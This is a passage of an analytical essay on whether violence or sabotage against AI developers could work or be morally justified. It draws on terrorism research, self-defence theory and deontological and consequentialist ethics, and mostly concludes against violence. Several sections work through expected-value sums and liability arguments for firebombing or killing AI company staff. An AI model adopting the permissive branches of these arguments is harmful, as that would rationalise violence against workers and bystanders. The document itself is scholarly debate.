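He explains this with a theory from social psychology, which holds that people tend to infer what someone wants from the effects of their actions. If a boy sees his mother close a door and the room becomes quieter, he concludes that she wanted quiet. Attacks on civilians cause death and fear, so the country under attack concludes that the attackers want to destroy it, whatever they have demanded, and sees no point in making concessions. In the same way, if someone firebombs an executive's house to demand a treaty, most people will think the attacker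 wants the executive dead.

Other researchers, including Robert Pape, had reached the opposite conclusion. Pape studied suicide terrorism between 1980 and 2003 and linked six of 11 campaigns to significant policy changes by the target country. Abrahms objects that ten of the 11 campaigns targeted just three countries, and that Pape counted small gains, such as Israel's release of a Hamas leader from prison, while ignoring Israel's many arrests and killings of militants in the same period. But Pape's result suggests that terrorists sometimes gain something, even when they don't achieve their goals.

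Abrahms also agrees that terrorism often brings attention and support, but his count excludes both. The Palestinian cause became far more prominent at the United Nations after a series of hijackings and killings. Someone who thinks the public is ignoring a mortal danger might value that attention highly. But if Abrahms is right about how people infer motives, most of the attention would go to the attacker.

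Abrahms's sample may understate how often terrorism succeeds, because a group that had won and formed a government before 2001 would be unlikely to appear on an American list of terrorist organisations. One commenter on *Terrorism is bad actually* makes this point, saying that successful terrorists get "rebranded as liberators". Abrahms chose the State Department's list for a good reason, to avoid picking only famous victories, but it may have led him to miss some.

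*Do Terrorists Win?* (2016) raises the more basic problem that almost none of the studies in this field compare terrorist groups with otherwise similar groups that don't use terrorism. Without that comparison, the 7% success rate is hard to interpret. Terrorism would seem to help if similar peaceful groups succeeded 3% of the time, but to greatly reduce a group's chances if they succeeded 20% of the time.

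According to *The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the research, a later study by Abrahms (2012) found that attacking civilians was still associated with failure after accounting for how strong the groups and their opponents were and how much the groups demanded. This makes it less likely that attacks on civilians fail only because weak groups carry them out. But the study compares two kinds of violence, so it doesn't show whether either works better than peaceful campaigning.

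Abrahms wrote in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015) that other researchers had confirmed his findings with different samples, and that hardly any of the thousands of terrorist groups since about 1970 had achieved their political demands by attacking civilians. His account deserves some caution because he is a leading participant in the debate he is summarizing. Still, he reports so few victories among thousands of groups that small changes in the counting would not make success common.

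### What violence does to public support

A treaty would need public support, and experiments can measure how people react to violence more directly than historical research can. In a typical experiment, people read about a violent or a nonviolent movement and then say how willing they are to support it. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 results from 4,598 participants. Support for nonviolent movements was modestly higher, by 0.25 standard deviations. This means the average person who read about a nonviolent movement was more supportive than about 60% of those who read about a violent one.

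The 0.25 is the difference between the effects of nonviolence and violence. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay mistakenly presents it as the effect of nonviolence alone, alongside an effect of −0.04 for violence. Some of the studies also had a neutral comparison group. Relative to that group, nonviolence raised people's willingness to help by 0.17 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = .090), and violence changed it by −0.03, which is practically nothing.

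These experiments therefore give no good evidence that violence drives supporters away. They suggest that a violent movement misses out on support it could have gained peacefully. Even that difference may be smaller than 0.25, because published studies reported larger effects than unpublished ones.

The experiments also use a broad definition of nonviolence. Orazani and colleagues counted blocking roads and peacefully occupying government buildings as nonviolent, because nobody intends physical harm to opponents or their property. The results are therefore not an argument against disruptive protest.

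These experiments may also miss the fear that real violence creates, because participants only read about a movement. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that a successful violent group frightens people out of criticising it. That could help a group that wants people to keep quiet, but it would be less useful to a movement that needs legislators to pass a law and enforce it for decades.

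A larger experiment, reported in Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, found a stronger preference for nonviolence. The researchers surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in autumn 2019 and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results. Nonviolent tactics strongly increased support compared with violent ones, mainly because people thought nonviolence was morally right and less because they thought it worked better. Even an attacker who could prove that violence works would therefore have trouble winning these people over.

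Evidence from elections suggests that violence can set a cause back. Commons Library's *Protest Movements* describes a 2020 study by Wasow of civil rights protests in the United States in the 1960s. States with nonviolent protests tended to vote more for the Democrats, in line with the protesters' aims, while states with more violent protests voted more for the Republicans. If the violence caused the shift towards the Republicans, it worked against those aims. Places with violent protests may have differed in other ways, and a riot is different from a planned attack on an executive. But AI policy has more in common with an American election than with a civil war, because voters choose the politicians who would have to approve a treaty.

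The evidence on protest in general is weaker than campaigners sometimes suggest. *Do Protests Work?* checked an influential review by the research group Social Change Lab against the best available studies. It found that the review's main claims were well supported but that the review overstated the strength of some of the evidence.

### When a violent fringe helps

Some researchers think a violent fringe can help the moderates in its movement, even if the fringe never gets what it wants. The idea is that a government facing both would rather deal with the moderates. Sociologists call the fringe a "radical flank".

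In *Better the Devil You Know?*, Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch (2019) studied nonviolent campaigns between 1946 and 2006, using data they collected on terrorist attacks by factions that shared a campaign's overall aims. When such attacks occurred, campaigns with a hierarchy and a centralised leadership were more likely to make substantial political gains.

Their explanation is that the government fears the violence will grow. It can't easily reward the terrorists, since that would encourage others, but it can make concessions to the moderates and hope that this leaves the terrorists without followers. The concessions make sense only if the moderates can keep their supporters from joining the terrorists, which is much easier for an organisation with recognised leaders and a chain of command.

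One of their examples is Thailand in 2006, where a large and mostly peaceful movement wanted the prime minister, Thaksin Shinawatra, to resign. Terrorist attacks occurred in January. Thaksin called new elections in February, and in his speech he mentioned intelligence reports that "ill-intentioned people" were trying to infiltrate the protests and start violence. The case fits the theory, but it's hard to say how much the attacks mattered, because the movement also included trade unions and factions of the army.

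In Sri Lanka the moderates were weak. The Tamil Tigers began as the violent fringe of a largely peaceful campaign for Tamil independence, then pushed the peaceful organisations aside. The civil war that followed lasted decades.

Other studies of violent fringes have had mixed results. As Belgioioso and colleagues report, Herbert Haines found that radical violence increased donations to moderate groups in the American civil rights movement. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found that fringe violence was generally associated with lower participation in nonviolent campaigns, and that its political effects were unpredictable at best.

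Violence could have such an effect on AI policy only if a government believed that scattered attacks on AI companies might grow beyond its control and that moderate campaigners could stop them. Neither belief seems likely at present. PauseAI can ban someone from its Discord server, but it can't assure a government that a treaty would end firebombings. Without that assurance, the government has little to gain from concessions and may prefer to spend more on the police.

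Belgioioso and colleagues don't recommend trying to produce the effect, even where it exists. They say that efforts to encourage violent factions normally do a nonviolent campaign more harm than good, and they found no case in their data of a mainstream nonviolent organisation working with the terrorists.

### How much of this applies to AI?

Stephan and Chenoweth excluded major social and economic campaigns, including the American civil rights movement, so their study covers almost no campaigns that resemble an attempt to regulate an industry. A treaty on AI demands less than the fall of a government in one respect, because no ruler has to give up power, but several rival governments would have to agree to it. *The effectiveness of terrorism* reports that groups with larger goals are less likely to make gains, and a worldwide ban on a technology is a very large goal.

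Victims of attacks also differ in what they can concede. Israel could withdraw its troops from Lebanon because it had sent them there. If Yudkowsky is right about replacement, no AI executive can stop the development of superintelligence, however frightened he is.

Part of the theory about nonviolence applies well to AI. Stephan and Chenoweth argue that a movement gains when people on the other side change their minds, which they are less likely to do when the movement threatens their lives. Some employees of AI companies already worry about what they are building. They could refuse to do certain work, speak publicly about the dangers or support regulation, but they have much less reason to help a movement whose members might attack them at home.

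Most of this research, however, measures whether violence made a government change its policy. A saboteur who only wants to slow AI down doesn't need a policy change, so the 7% success rate for terrorist groups isn't direct evidence against sabotage. Whether sabotage would work depends on how quickly the industry could recover and how much harm the backlash would do.

### Useless, or only worse?

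One commenter complained that Yudkowsky's essay repeatedly relies on the claim that violence doesn't help, when it would be easier to defend the claim that violence does worse than peaceful methods. The evidence supports the commenter. Violent campaigns succeeded about a quarter of the time in Stephan and Chenoweth's data, and a violent fringe may occasionally help the moderates. The case that violence does worse than peaceful campaigning is much stronger, although it too relies on imperfect comparisons.

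The weaker claim, that campaigning works better than an attack, isn't enough to rule out violence. It implies only that a person who must choose between them should campaign. One person's attack doesn't stop thousands of other people from campaigning, and someone who is useless at politics might argue that a small contribution by violence is better than none. A less effective method can still be worth adding if it doesn't interfere with the better one.

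Much therefore depends on whether violence reduces support for the cause. Wasow's study suggests that it can turn voters against the cause, but the experiments that used a neutral comparison found almost no loss of support. The backlash against a single attack might therefore be quite small.

The delay would probably be small too. For a firebomb thrown at a house, one day is a generous estimate. If a month's delay raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, a day's delay raises it by about 0.003 percentage points. Under the same assumptions about the treaty as before, the attack would do more harm than good if it lowered the chance of a treaty from 10% to below about 9.993%.

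## Would force against AI developers count as self-defence?

Someone who thinks AI developers are about to kill everyone can appeal to self-defence rather than expected value to justify force against them. A woman who kills a man to stop him murdering her doesn't have to show that the world is better off for it. If three men try to murder her together, most people think she may kill all three, even though more people die that way. Most people also think a passer-by may use force to rescue her, so the argument extends to defending others.

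The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts killing a would-be murderer in self-defence with diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one workman. If the engineer who diverts it acts rightly, it is because five deaths are so much worse than one. The workman still had a right to his life, and many people would say that his death calls for compensation. A would-be murderer has no such right against his intended victim. Philosophers say that he is liable to defensive harm, meaning that harming him to stop the threat does not wrong him, because the threat is unjust and he is responsible for it. He can't demand compensation, and he may not fight back.

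A plea of self-defence works only if AI developers resemble the murderer. If they resemble the workman, an attacker is sacrificing innocent people for a greater good and needs a different defence.

### What a defender has to show

Philosophers and lawyers usually ask for some or all of the following:

- Somebody faces an unjust threat, meaning a harm to which they are not themselves liable.
- The person on the receiving end of the force is liable.
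- The force is necessary, because nothing less harmful would do.
- It is proportionate. Nobody may use a flamethrower to prevent a slap.
- The attack is imminent.
- The force has a reasonable prospect of success.

The requirement that a threat be imminent matters more to lawyers than to philosophers, and the encyclopedia article has no separate section on it. The requirement that defensive force have a chance of success is contentious because it seems to forbid hopeless resistance, which hardly anyone wants to condemn.

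No published philosophical paper appears to apply these conditions to AI developers. The closest argument, in Arridge's *Should We Blow Up a Pipeline?* (2023), concerns companies that cause climate change. Arridge argues that some of these companies knowingly and avoidably contribute a great deal to a severe harm, and that anyone who culpably and wrongly harms others becomes liable to defensive harm that is effective and proportionate. On this view, victims or people acting for them may inflict that harm, and destroying a company's property can qualify. Arridge concludes only that such sabotage has a point in its favour, which danger to bystanders or a political backlash might outweigh. The argument covers damage to property, and the aggressors in it are companies rather than their employees.

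The moral principles still apply if AI companies replace oil companies in the argument. It is harder to establish the factual claims that the harm is coming, that the companies are culpable for it, and that destroying their property would reduce it. The principles are also disputed, and Flanigan argues in *From Self-Defense to Violent Protest* that extending the ethics of defence to politics permits much less violence than its advocates suppose.

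### Is a developer liable?

On most of the leading accounts, people are liable to defensive force only if they pose a real threat. If superintelligence would be harmless, or if nobody ever manages to build it, the people trying to build it threaten nobody. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% must therefore accept a 95% chance that an attack would hurt people who had done nothing to lose their rights. At an estimate of 95%, that chance falls to 5%, so on this point a high estimate does strengthen the inference to support for violence.

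Uncertainty about whether AI will cause harm doesn't by itself rule out self-defence against its developers. If a stranger loads one bullet into a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and aims at someone's head, the target may use force to stop him, even though the gun probably won't fire. A critic of the AI companies will say that they are imposing a similar risk on everyone. One difference is that the revolver's odds are known, whereas LeCun and Yudkowsky give almost opposite estimates of the risk from AI. Alexander (2011), in *Self-Defense*, pointed out that all self-defence comes before the harm it aims to prevent, yet almost nobody had worked out how probable that harm must be to justify force.

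Good faith is another consideration. The anonymous poster's drunk driver meant no harm, but he is an easy case because getting drunk before driving is already blameworthy. Philosophers argue about the harder case of a sober driver who maintains her car and drives carefully. She loses control through no fault of her own and will kill a pedestrian unless the pedestrian kills her first.

Kimberly Ferzan thinks only people who are to blame for a threat are liable to defensive force, so the driver is not. Judith Jarvis Thomson thinks the driver is liable simply because she will otherwise kill someone she has no right to kill, and says the same of a man whom the wind blows down a well onto somebody at the bottom. Jeff McMahan takes a position in between. He thinks the driver is liable because she chose to drive knowing that it carries some risk, which makes it fairer for her to be harmed than for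 the pedestrian to be. The falling man made no such choice, so McMahan thinks he keeps his rights.

If AI were going to kill everyone, its developers would probably be liable on both Thomson's and McMahan's views. Many of them know the danger far better than the driver knows hers. As the philosopher Torres recounts, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he now runs a company that is trying to build it. On Ferzan's view, liability would depend largely on the individual. A researcher who honestly concluded, after studying the evidence carefully, that the risk was tiny might be blameless.

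Jonathan Quong offers the driver a better defence. He argues that careful driving does so much good overall that pedestrians have no right to have others refrain from it. An AI company might claim the same for its work, given the medicines and prosperity it hopes to produce. That claim would be easier to accept from LeCun than from somebody who thinks the work has a 25% chance of ending in disaster.

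Some developers who take the danger seriously also argue that superintelligence is coming anyway and will be safer if careful people build it first. McMahan, Quong and Helen Frowe all hold that people who are justified in endangering others are not liable to defensive force. If these developers are right, attacking them would be like attacking the engineer who diverts the trolley. Philosophers disagree about whether developers who are sincere but mistaken are liable. David Clark objects that Quong's theory would exempt anyone who wrongly believed he was choosing the lesser evil.

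Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for someone who bears some responsibility for a wrongful threat but isn't culpable. The category includes people who engage in a risky activity because they reasonably but mistakenly believe it will do no wrongful harm. Several philosophers think such people are liable to less harm than a culpable person who poses the same threat. Quong disagrees. He thinks victims may use the same force against a man who picks a fight after friends have secretly spiked his drinks as against a man who picks the same fight sober.

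### Small shares of a large danger

Thousands of people work on advanced AI, and if one of them left, somebody else would do the job. This is a reason to doubt that any one of them counts as a threat to humanity, but it may not be decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case in which a man holds his victim down in a bath and offers $20 to anyone who will help to fill it. A hundred and ten people each pour in one litre, and 100 litres are enough to drown the victim. No single helper makes a difference, yet it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape.

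So a researcher can't avoid liability just by pointing out that a colleague would have done the same work. But killing a helper has to save the victim, who would still drown in the remaining 109 litres. Eleven helpers would have to be killed to bring the water below 100 litres, and even that would fail if the man could offer another $20 to somebody else. Killing a replaceable helper is useless unless it does more than remove his litre, such as frightening the others away, and with AI, trying to frighten others away might backfire.

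The helpers in the bath example also know what the bath is for. Some philosophers think that people who join a shared project can be liable for what the others do, even if they contribute nothing themselves. Their example is a lookout who falls asleep during a bank robbery in which the gang threatens to kill a witness. Unlike the lookout, who agreed to take part in a robbery, most employees of an AI company presumably joined to build something they expect people to survive.

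Another complication is that the superintelligence would do the killing, not the developers. A few philosophers hold that only whoever poses the direct threat is liable to lethal force. That seems too generous to the developers. If one person makes arrows, a second dips them in poison and a third fires them, it is hard to believe that only the archer bears any responsibility.

Looser standards make it hard to say who is not liable. Chip makers, power companies and investors all contribute to AI. If supplying a litre of water is enough to make someone liable, paying for a monthly AI subscription might be too. McMahan would narrow this down by directing defensive harm at whoever is most responsible. With AI, that would probably mean company leaders, but Yudkowsky thinks the work would continue without them.

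Arridge concentrates on companies partly because a company contributes far more to climate change than any individual does. A company can make decisions that no single employee makes, and Arridge argues that it can therefore be culpable in its own right. It doesn't follow that its employees are liable to injury, or even that they have done anything wrong.

### Proportion and numbers

Proportionality weighs the harm that force would do against the good it would achieve. Few people would call killing one liable person excessive if it would save 8 billion lives, but an enormous danger doesn't make a useless act proportionate. Most attacks would also endanger people with no connection to AI, such as neighbours or firefighters. These people are not liable to be harmed, so harming them requires the much stronger kind of justification that the engineer has for killing the workman.

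If developers are liable, it is unclear how many of them a defender may kill. Frances Kamm argues that a defender should compare the threat with the harm to each attacker separately, and that if each harm is proportionate, the total is too. On this view, killing 10,000 liable employees would be proportionate if killing each one were. Many philosophers find that unacceptable, particularly when the attackers are not fully to blame, but they have not agreed on a limit. The missing ceiling that the Dossier complains about is therefore also a problem for the ordinary morality of self-defence.

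### A threat that may be years away

The usual legal rule allows force only against an imminent attack. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so a plea of self-defence fails this test. Even someone who expects one within two years isn't facing an attack that is imminent in the legal sense.

*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues for dropping the imminence requirement. If force is the only way to prevent an attack, a rule that makes victims wait takes away their only defence. Suppose a kidnapper intends to kill his prisoner on Friday, and she can overpower him only while he is asleep on Wednesday. The requirement would forbid her to use force on Wednesday, when it could still save her.

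The danger Yudkowsky describes has much the same structure. If a superintelligence would be too powerful to stop once it existed, the last chance to stop it would come earlier, perhaps when nothing alarming seemed to be happening. This weakens the objection that the threat is not imminent.

But the prisoner can explain why it has to be Wednesday. Somebody who attacks an AI company this year would need an equally good reason for not waiting until next year and campaigning in the meantime. When a threat is distant, other people have time to deal with it, the evidence may improve, and the people responsible may change their minds. An imminent attack removes those possibilities. If the attack isn't imminent, the defender has to show that they are gone.

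*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers the danger under human rights law, which typically permits lethal force to prevent an imminent threat to life, and in law enforcement only when absolutely necessary. The paper accepts that no scientific or military purpose could justify AI development that led to human extinction. It proposes regulation as the remedy and argues that states have a duty to introduce it.

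### While peaceful options remain

Necessity doesn't always require the least harmful option. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than injure a bystander somewhat less severely, because only the attacker is liable to be harmed. The chances of success matter too. If killing an attacker has a 90% chance of saving the victim and breaking his arm has only a 10% chance, killing him seems permissible. If breaking his arm has a 70% chance, killing him may not be permissible.

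Arridge relaxes the condition further, using the example of an attacker so ticklish that his victim could stop him with a feather. The victim has a feather but no reason to think it would work, so she hits him hard instead. Arridge thinks this does not wrong the attacker, because a defender needs an option that is likely to succeed and that she could reasonably know about. On this view, sabotage might be permissible even if peaceful protest could in principle achieve the same result, if protest was less likely to do so.

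This standard is easier for someone defending the inference to meet, because it requires only a good reason to think that violence is more likely to work than campaigning, not proof that campaigning is hopeless. But the available evidence suggests that violence is less likely to work. The victim with the feather also has only a few seconds and one attempt, while campaigners can try one approach after another.

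Proposals to restrict AI development have some public support. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the institute's polling found 64% of Americans oppose developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The paper also uses game theory to examine the common assumption that a pause would go against each country's interests.

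Slow political progress is weak evidence that legislatures and courts will never act. Polls don't stop companies from building AI, though, and a person who has watched them press ahead for years may conclude that the political system doesn't respond to the public. Combating Terrorism Center's *Beyond Misuse* identifies that perception as a recurring element in violence against new technologies. What counts as an available option does depend partly on the defender's evidence, so a victim who doesn't know about a hidden trapdoor doesn't have to escape through it. But legislatures and courts are not hidden. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would let states use airstrikes, treats them as a last resort after all other diplomacy has failed.

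Violence may also destroy the peaceful options. Suppose a victim could stop an attacker with either a Taser or a gun, but throws the Taser away and then shoots him dead. It is doubtful that the killing counts as necessary, since the victim discarded the alternative. If *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* is right that attacks could end the chance of an international agreement, a violent campaigner could not easily claim later that only violence was left. Jonas Haeg argues that a defender's past choices don't matter in this way against a culpable attacker, but do make force harder to justify against one who isn't culpable. Many AI developers would say they aren't culpable.

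Philosophers disagree about whether unnecessary force wrongs a person who is responsible for a threat. On one view it does, because nobody is liable to more harm than is necessary. As The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground?* explains, this has the awkward result that a murderer might be entitled to defend himself against a victim who could have escaped. On the rival view, the murderer is liable either way, but killing him unnecessarily is still impermissible. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, argues that culpable attackers, but not innocent ones, lose some of their rights against unnecessary force. Whichever view is right, showing that AI developers are liable would not be enough to make an unnecessary attack on their company permissible.

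### Fighting back in vain

In the hardest case for the success condition, a gang has surrounded a man called Wayne in his shelter and will certainly kill him. He has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them first. Shooting them won't save his life, so it can't be necessary for saving it, and under a strict theory he may not shoot. Daniel Statman thinks this implication refutes the theory, and most people probably agree that Wayne may shoot.

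A person who has given up on humanity's survival might claim the same permission, arguing that if the developers are going to kill everyone whatever anybody does, their victims may at least hit back. This is different from claiming that an attack would partly succeed by buying time.

Statman argues that Wayne may shoot because he is defending his honour, even though he can't defend his life. Frowe has defended a similar view. *Defending Honor and Beyond* (2018) replies that such resistance expresses something valuable but doesn't defend anything. Other philosophers regard such resistance as a form of protest. *Honorable Survivors* describes Joseph Bowen's objection that honour-based justifications permit too much.

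None of these explanations fits AI developers well. The gang wants Wayne dead and treats his life as worthless, whereas AI developers don't want anyone dead and would die with everybody else. One could still argue that gambling with people's lives without asking them is an insult that deserves an answer. But Wayne has only a gun and a few minutes in which to respond, while someone who objects to AI development can march, publish, sue or go on hunger strike. Killing therefore isn't necessary for protest any more than it is for defence.

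Wayne's shots also harm nobody outside the gang. Suppose instead that the gang is holding other hostages, and a negotiator has a small chance of getting them out. If Wayne's last bullets would end the talks, he no longer seems free to fire them, even if his own death is certain. An attack on an AI company is closer to this second case as long as anybody has a chance of winning a treaty or making AI safe. To claim the same permission Wayne has in the original case, the attacker would have to be sure that nobody still has such a chance.

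Wayne is also defending only himself. Many philosophers think that defending other people requires their consent, or at least that they haven't refused, and most of humanity would presumably refuse to have anyone firebomb a house on its behalf. Refusals might not matter much if an attack would save lives. According to one account, a rescuer must disregard the benefit to everyone who refuses, but even if only one person in a thousand accepted, there would still be 8 million people to save. A futile attack would save none of them and could at most defend their honour, and people who refuse that kind of help have presumably decided that their honour doesn't need it.

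## Do moral rules against violence hold when everyone's life is at stake?

Self-defence justifies force only against people who are liable to it, and an attack on an AI company could also kill people who aren't. An attacker who accepts this can still argue that the rule against killing innocent people is outweighed when everyone's life is at stake.

Someone might refuse to commit an act of violence even if it would lower the risk of extinction. They might believe that killing innocent people is wrong whatever it achieves, or that everyone does better when people follow a rule against it. They might also distrust their own judgement that this case is an exception.

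### The surgeon and the hiker

Most people think a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give his organs to five people who would otherwise die. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called such rules "side constraints". They limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal, including preventing murders, so under a side constraint against murder, a surgeon may not commit one murder even to prevent five others.

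If the rule against killing is a side constraint, premise 4 of the inference is false for an attack that kills innocent people. Nobody has to estimate the risk difference first, just as the surgeon doesn't have to check how many people are waiting for organs.

Moral constraints protect property much less strongly than people. In the philosopher Joel Feinberg's example, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks he may do this, though he should pay for the damage later. If he may burn a stranger's furniture to save one life, destroying a company's computers to save 8 billion people can hardly be wrong just because the company owns them. Someone who rejects sabotage on moral grounds therefore needs a further reason, such as the danger to bystanders or the harm to society when people settle disputes this way.

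### A rule for everyone

Consequentialists, who judge everything by its results, can defend firm rules too. Rule consequentialists think an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted them. In his two-level theory, R. M. Hare argued that people should make a habit of following simple, firm principles and work out consequences only when they have time to reflect on which principles to adopt. He thought only an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and no biases could safely judge each act on its merits.

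*Terrorism is bad actually* mentions an "obvious deontological reason" against violence, meaning a moral constraint, but mainly makes an argument closer to rule consequentialism. Many people in history have believed they were saving their country or the world, and the post accepts that some of them were right. It argues that if they had all resorted to violence and nobody had restrained them, everyone would have been worse off. The rule against violence therefore applies even to people whose cause really is the most important one, because exempting them would also exempt everyone who wrongly believes the same about their own cause. A reply to *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?*, the anonymous poster's 2023 question, defends the taboo more bluntly by saying that people who consider their own case an exception are nearly always mistaken.

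But Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist, includes a rule in his ideal set that requires people to prevent disasters, even if they have to break other rules. Without it, his theory would forbid lying to save a city. Extinction is the worst possible disaster, so Hooker's rule might seem to permit violence to prevent it.

For a rule consequentialist, whether the rule against killing should have an exception for preventing extinction depends on how people would use it. If people may lie to prevent a disaster, those who misjudge the situation will tell some unnecessary lies. If they may kill whenever they believe it would prevent extinction, those who are mistaken will commit murders, including members of doomsday cults and people who have misread a paper about AI. Those murders count against the exception. It could still be worth having if it reliably saved humanity on the one occasion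 that mattered, but someone would have to show that it did.

A reader of *Terrorism is bad actually*, the former MIRI donor who wondered about gaining a month or two of normal life, also argued that if cooperation is hopeless and the end is near, "fretting about our democratic institutions has already become irrelevant". A rule meant to preserve society seems to lose its point when society is about to end.

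That would be a good argument for someone who knew the end was near. Someone who only believes it might be wrong, and the institutions might have lasted for centuries, in which case the attack would have damaged them for nothing. Even if the end is near, people still live together until it comes. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* suggested that the end of the world is one of the times when people most need to trust each other, but was not confident that ordinary morality holds in such extreme situations.

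### Minds that misjudge exceptions

Yudkowsky wrote about exceptions to moral rules in October 2008, long before anyone connected the problem with attacks on AI companies. His essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* begins with revolutionaries who sincerely believe they are morally better than the rulers they want to replace, but who become corrupt after taking power. Yudkowsky suggests that this pattern evolved because ancestors who behaved this way had more children. The revolutionaries need not be lying about their motives, since believing they are acting for the good of the tribe helps bring them to power.

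Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If human minds work this way, the feeling that it would be right to seize power or kill someone for the common good is poor evidence that it would be. His remedy is a rule that nobody may murder for the tribe's benefit, which sounds contradictory because the rule itself is meant to benefit the tribe. He words a similar rule against cheating to seize power so that it applies even when seizing power really would help the tribe. He thinks that if the rule covered only cases where seizing power seems to help, people would reply that in their own case it really does.

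This gives him a possible answer to philosophers who ask whether it would be right to push one person in front of a train to save five. They stipulate that the push will certainly work and that nothing else will. A human could reply that someone with an unreliable mind can never know that. Yudkowsky thinks this reply evades the question, because the world is harsh enough to force such choices on people. He also denies that prohibitions on killing are right independently of their consequences. He thinks humans get better results by following them, and that a society of AIs with accurate judgement wouldn't need them. Those AIs are much like Hare's archangel.

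"Ethical Injunctions", a companion essay from the same month, gives another reason for such rules. Some acts occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person deciding never thought of. Yudkowsky compares acting on an apparent exception to buying a lottery ticket. Some tickets win, but the possibility of winning doesn't justify buying one.

Yudkowsky argues that people who know about these problems still can't reliably correct for them by redoing the calculation, because they would be using the same unreliable mind. He has also noticed that when people think they have outgrown their ethics, they always argue for more lenient rules. If they were only correcting errors, some of the corrections should make the rules stricter.

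A made-up example illustrates his argument. Of 10,000 people who consider killing someone for the greater good, 10 face a genuine exception to the rule against killing, and nine of those 10 recognise it. Of the other 9,990, 2%, or about 200 people, wrongly conclude that they face an exception. Only about 4% of the people who are convinced are right, even though nearly everyone judges their own case correctly.

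A naive expected-value reasoner might still think that 4% is enough to justify attacking. Suppose each justified attack lowers the probability of extinction by 0.001, which saves 8 million lives on average, and each mistaken attack kills 10 people and has no other effect. Someone who is convinced but doesn't know whether their attack would be justified or mistaken would expect to save about 340,000 lives by attacking.

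The result changes if mistaken attacks also make extinction more likely. If each raises the probability by 0.0001, a tenth of the reduction a justified attack achieves, the 200 mistaken attacks cause 160 million deaths on average, while the nine justified ones prevent 72 million. Everyone, including the nine people whose attacks would be justified, would then do better by following a rule against killing. So to answer someone who expects mistaken attacks to be harmless to humanity as a whole, the essays must rely on either the evidence of a backlash or a moral constraint that doesn't depend on the total number of lives saved.

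Early readers of the two essays found other weaknesses. One said he would have set off a bomb in Hitler's car in 1942, even with babies nearby, and that a selfish bias couldn't explain this because the SS would probably have tortured him to death. Nor could it explain why someone would attack an AI company while expecting to spend decades in prison. A wish to be the hero who saved the world might bias such a person, but Yudkowsky's account fits them less well because it describes revolutionaries who end up in power. His point about unforeseen disasters fits them better because it also applies to selfless people.

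Another reader asked how people should choose which rules to keep even when they can think of a clever argument for breaking them. A dictator would want "never question our noble leader" to be one of those rules. The case for including the rule against murder is much stronger, but people have to use judgement to recognize that.

Yudkowsky doubted that any such rule could hold in every situation. In "Ethical Injunctions" he describes Norwegian saboteurs who, during the Second World War, sank a ferry carrying material for Germany's atomic programme, killing eighteen people. They decided not to warn the ferry's watchman, who had agreed to overlook their presence. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he still writes that he "can't say a word against it".

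### When the stakes are extinction

In a footnote, Nozick asked whether people may violate side constraints to avoid a moral catastrophe, but said that he hoped "largely to avoid" the question. Threshold deontologists think moral constraints hold until the harm to be averted passes some very high level, after which people may do what is needed to avert it. On their view, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five, or probably 500, but she may kill one to save a million.

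Many people who dislike consequentialism find this hard to resist. Bernard Williams, one of its best-known critics, imagined a traveller called Jim who arrives in a village where soldiers are about to shoot 20 innocent people. Their captain offers to let 19 go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot, though he objected to how easily utilitarians reach that answer.

Jim's victim would have died anyway, which makes the case uncomfortably similar to extinction. If AI is going to kill everyone in five years, a firefighter who dies in an attack on an AI company loses five years, and everyone else might gain the rest of their lives. The constraint then protects him for only five years, after which he dies in the catastrophe that the attack might have prevented.

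If moral constraints against violence ever give way, they surely do when violence would prevent the death of 8 billion people, so a threshold deontologist can't reject the inference just by saying that murder is wrong. But Jim knows how many people will live if he shoots, assuming the captain keeps his word. The attacker knows how terrible extinction would be, but not whether the attack would save anyone.

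### What has to pass the threshold?

If the rule against killing gives way above some threshold of harm, that threshold has to apply to the harm the killing would avert, not to the size of the disaster. If a plague were about to wipe out humanity, a doctor would still be wrong to kill a patient whose death would do nothing to stop it.

Suppose a threshold deontologist sets the threshold at a million lives and applies it to the average number an act would save. With 8 billion lives at stake, an attack that kills innocent people would have to lower the probability of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000. Under the naive formula, an attack that kills 10 people would save as many lives as it takes, on average, if it lowered that probability by 1.25 in a billion. The threshold deontologist therefore requires a reduction 100,000 times as large.

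If a month's delay raises humanity's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, as assumed earlier, a day's delay saves about 270,000 lives on average. A naive reasoner would readily accept an attack that killed 10 people to gain that day. A moral rule with a threshold of a million lives would forbid the attack even if it caused no backlash, because 270,000 is below the threshold.

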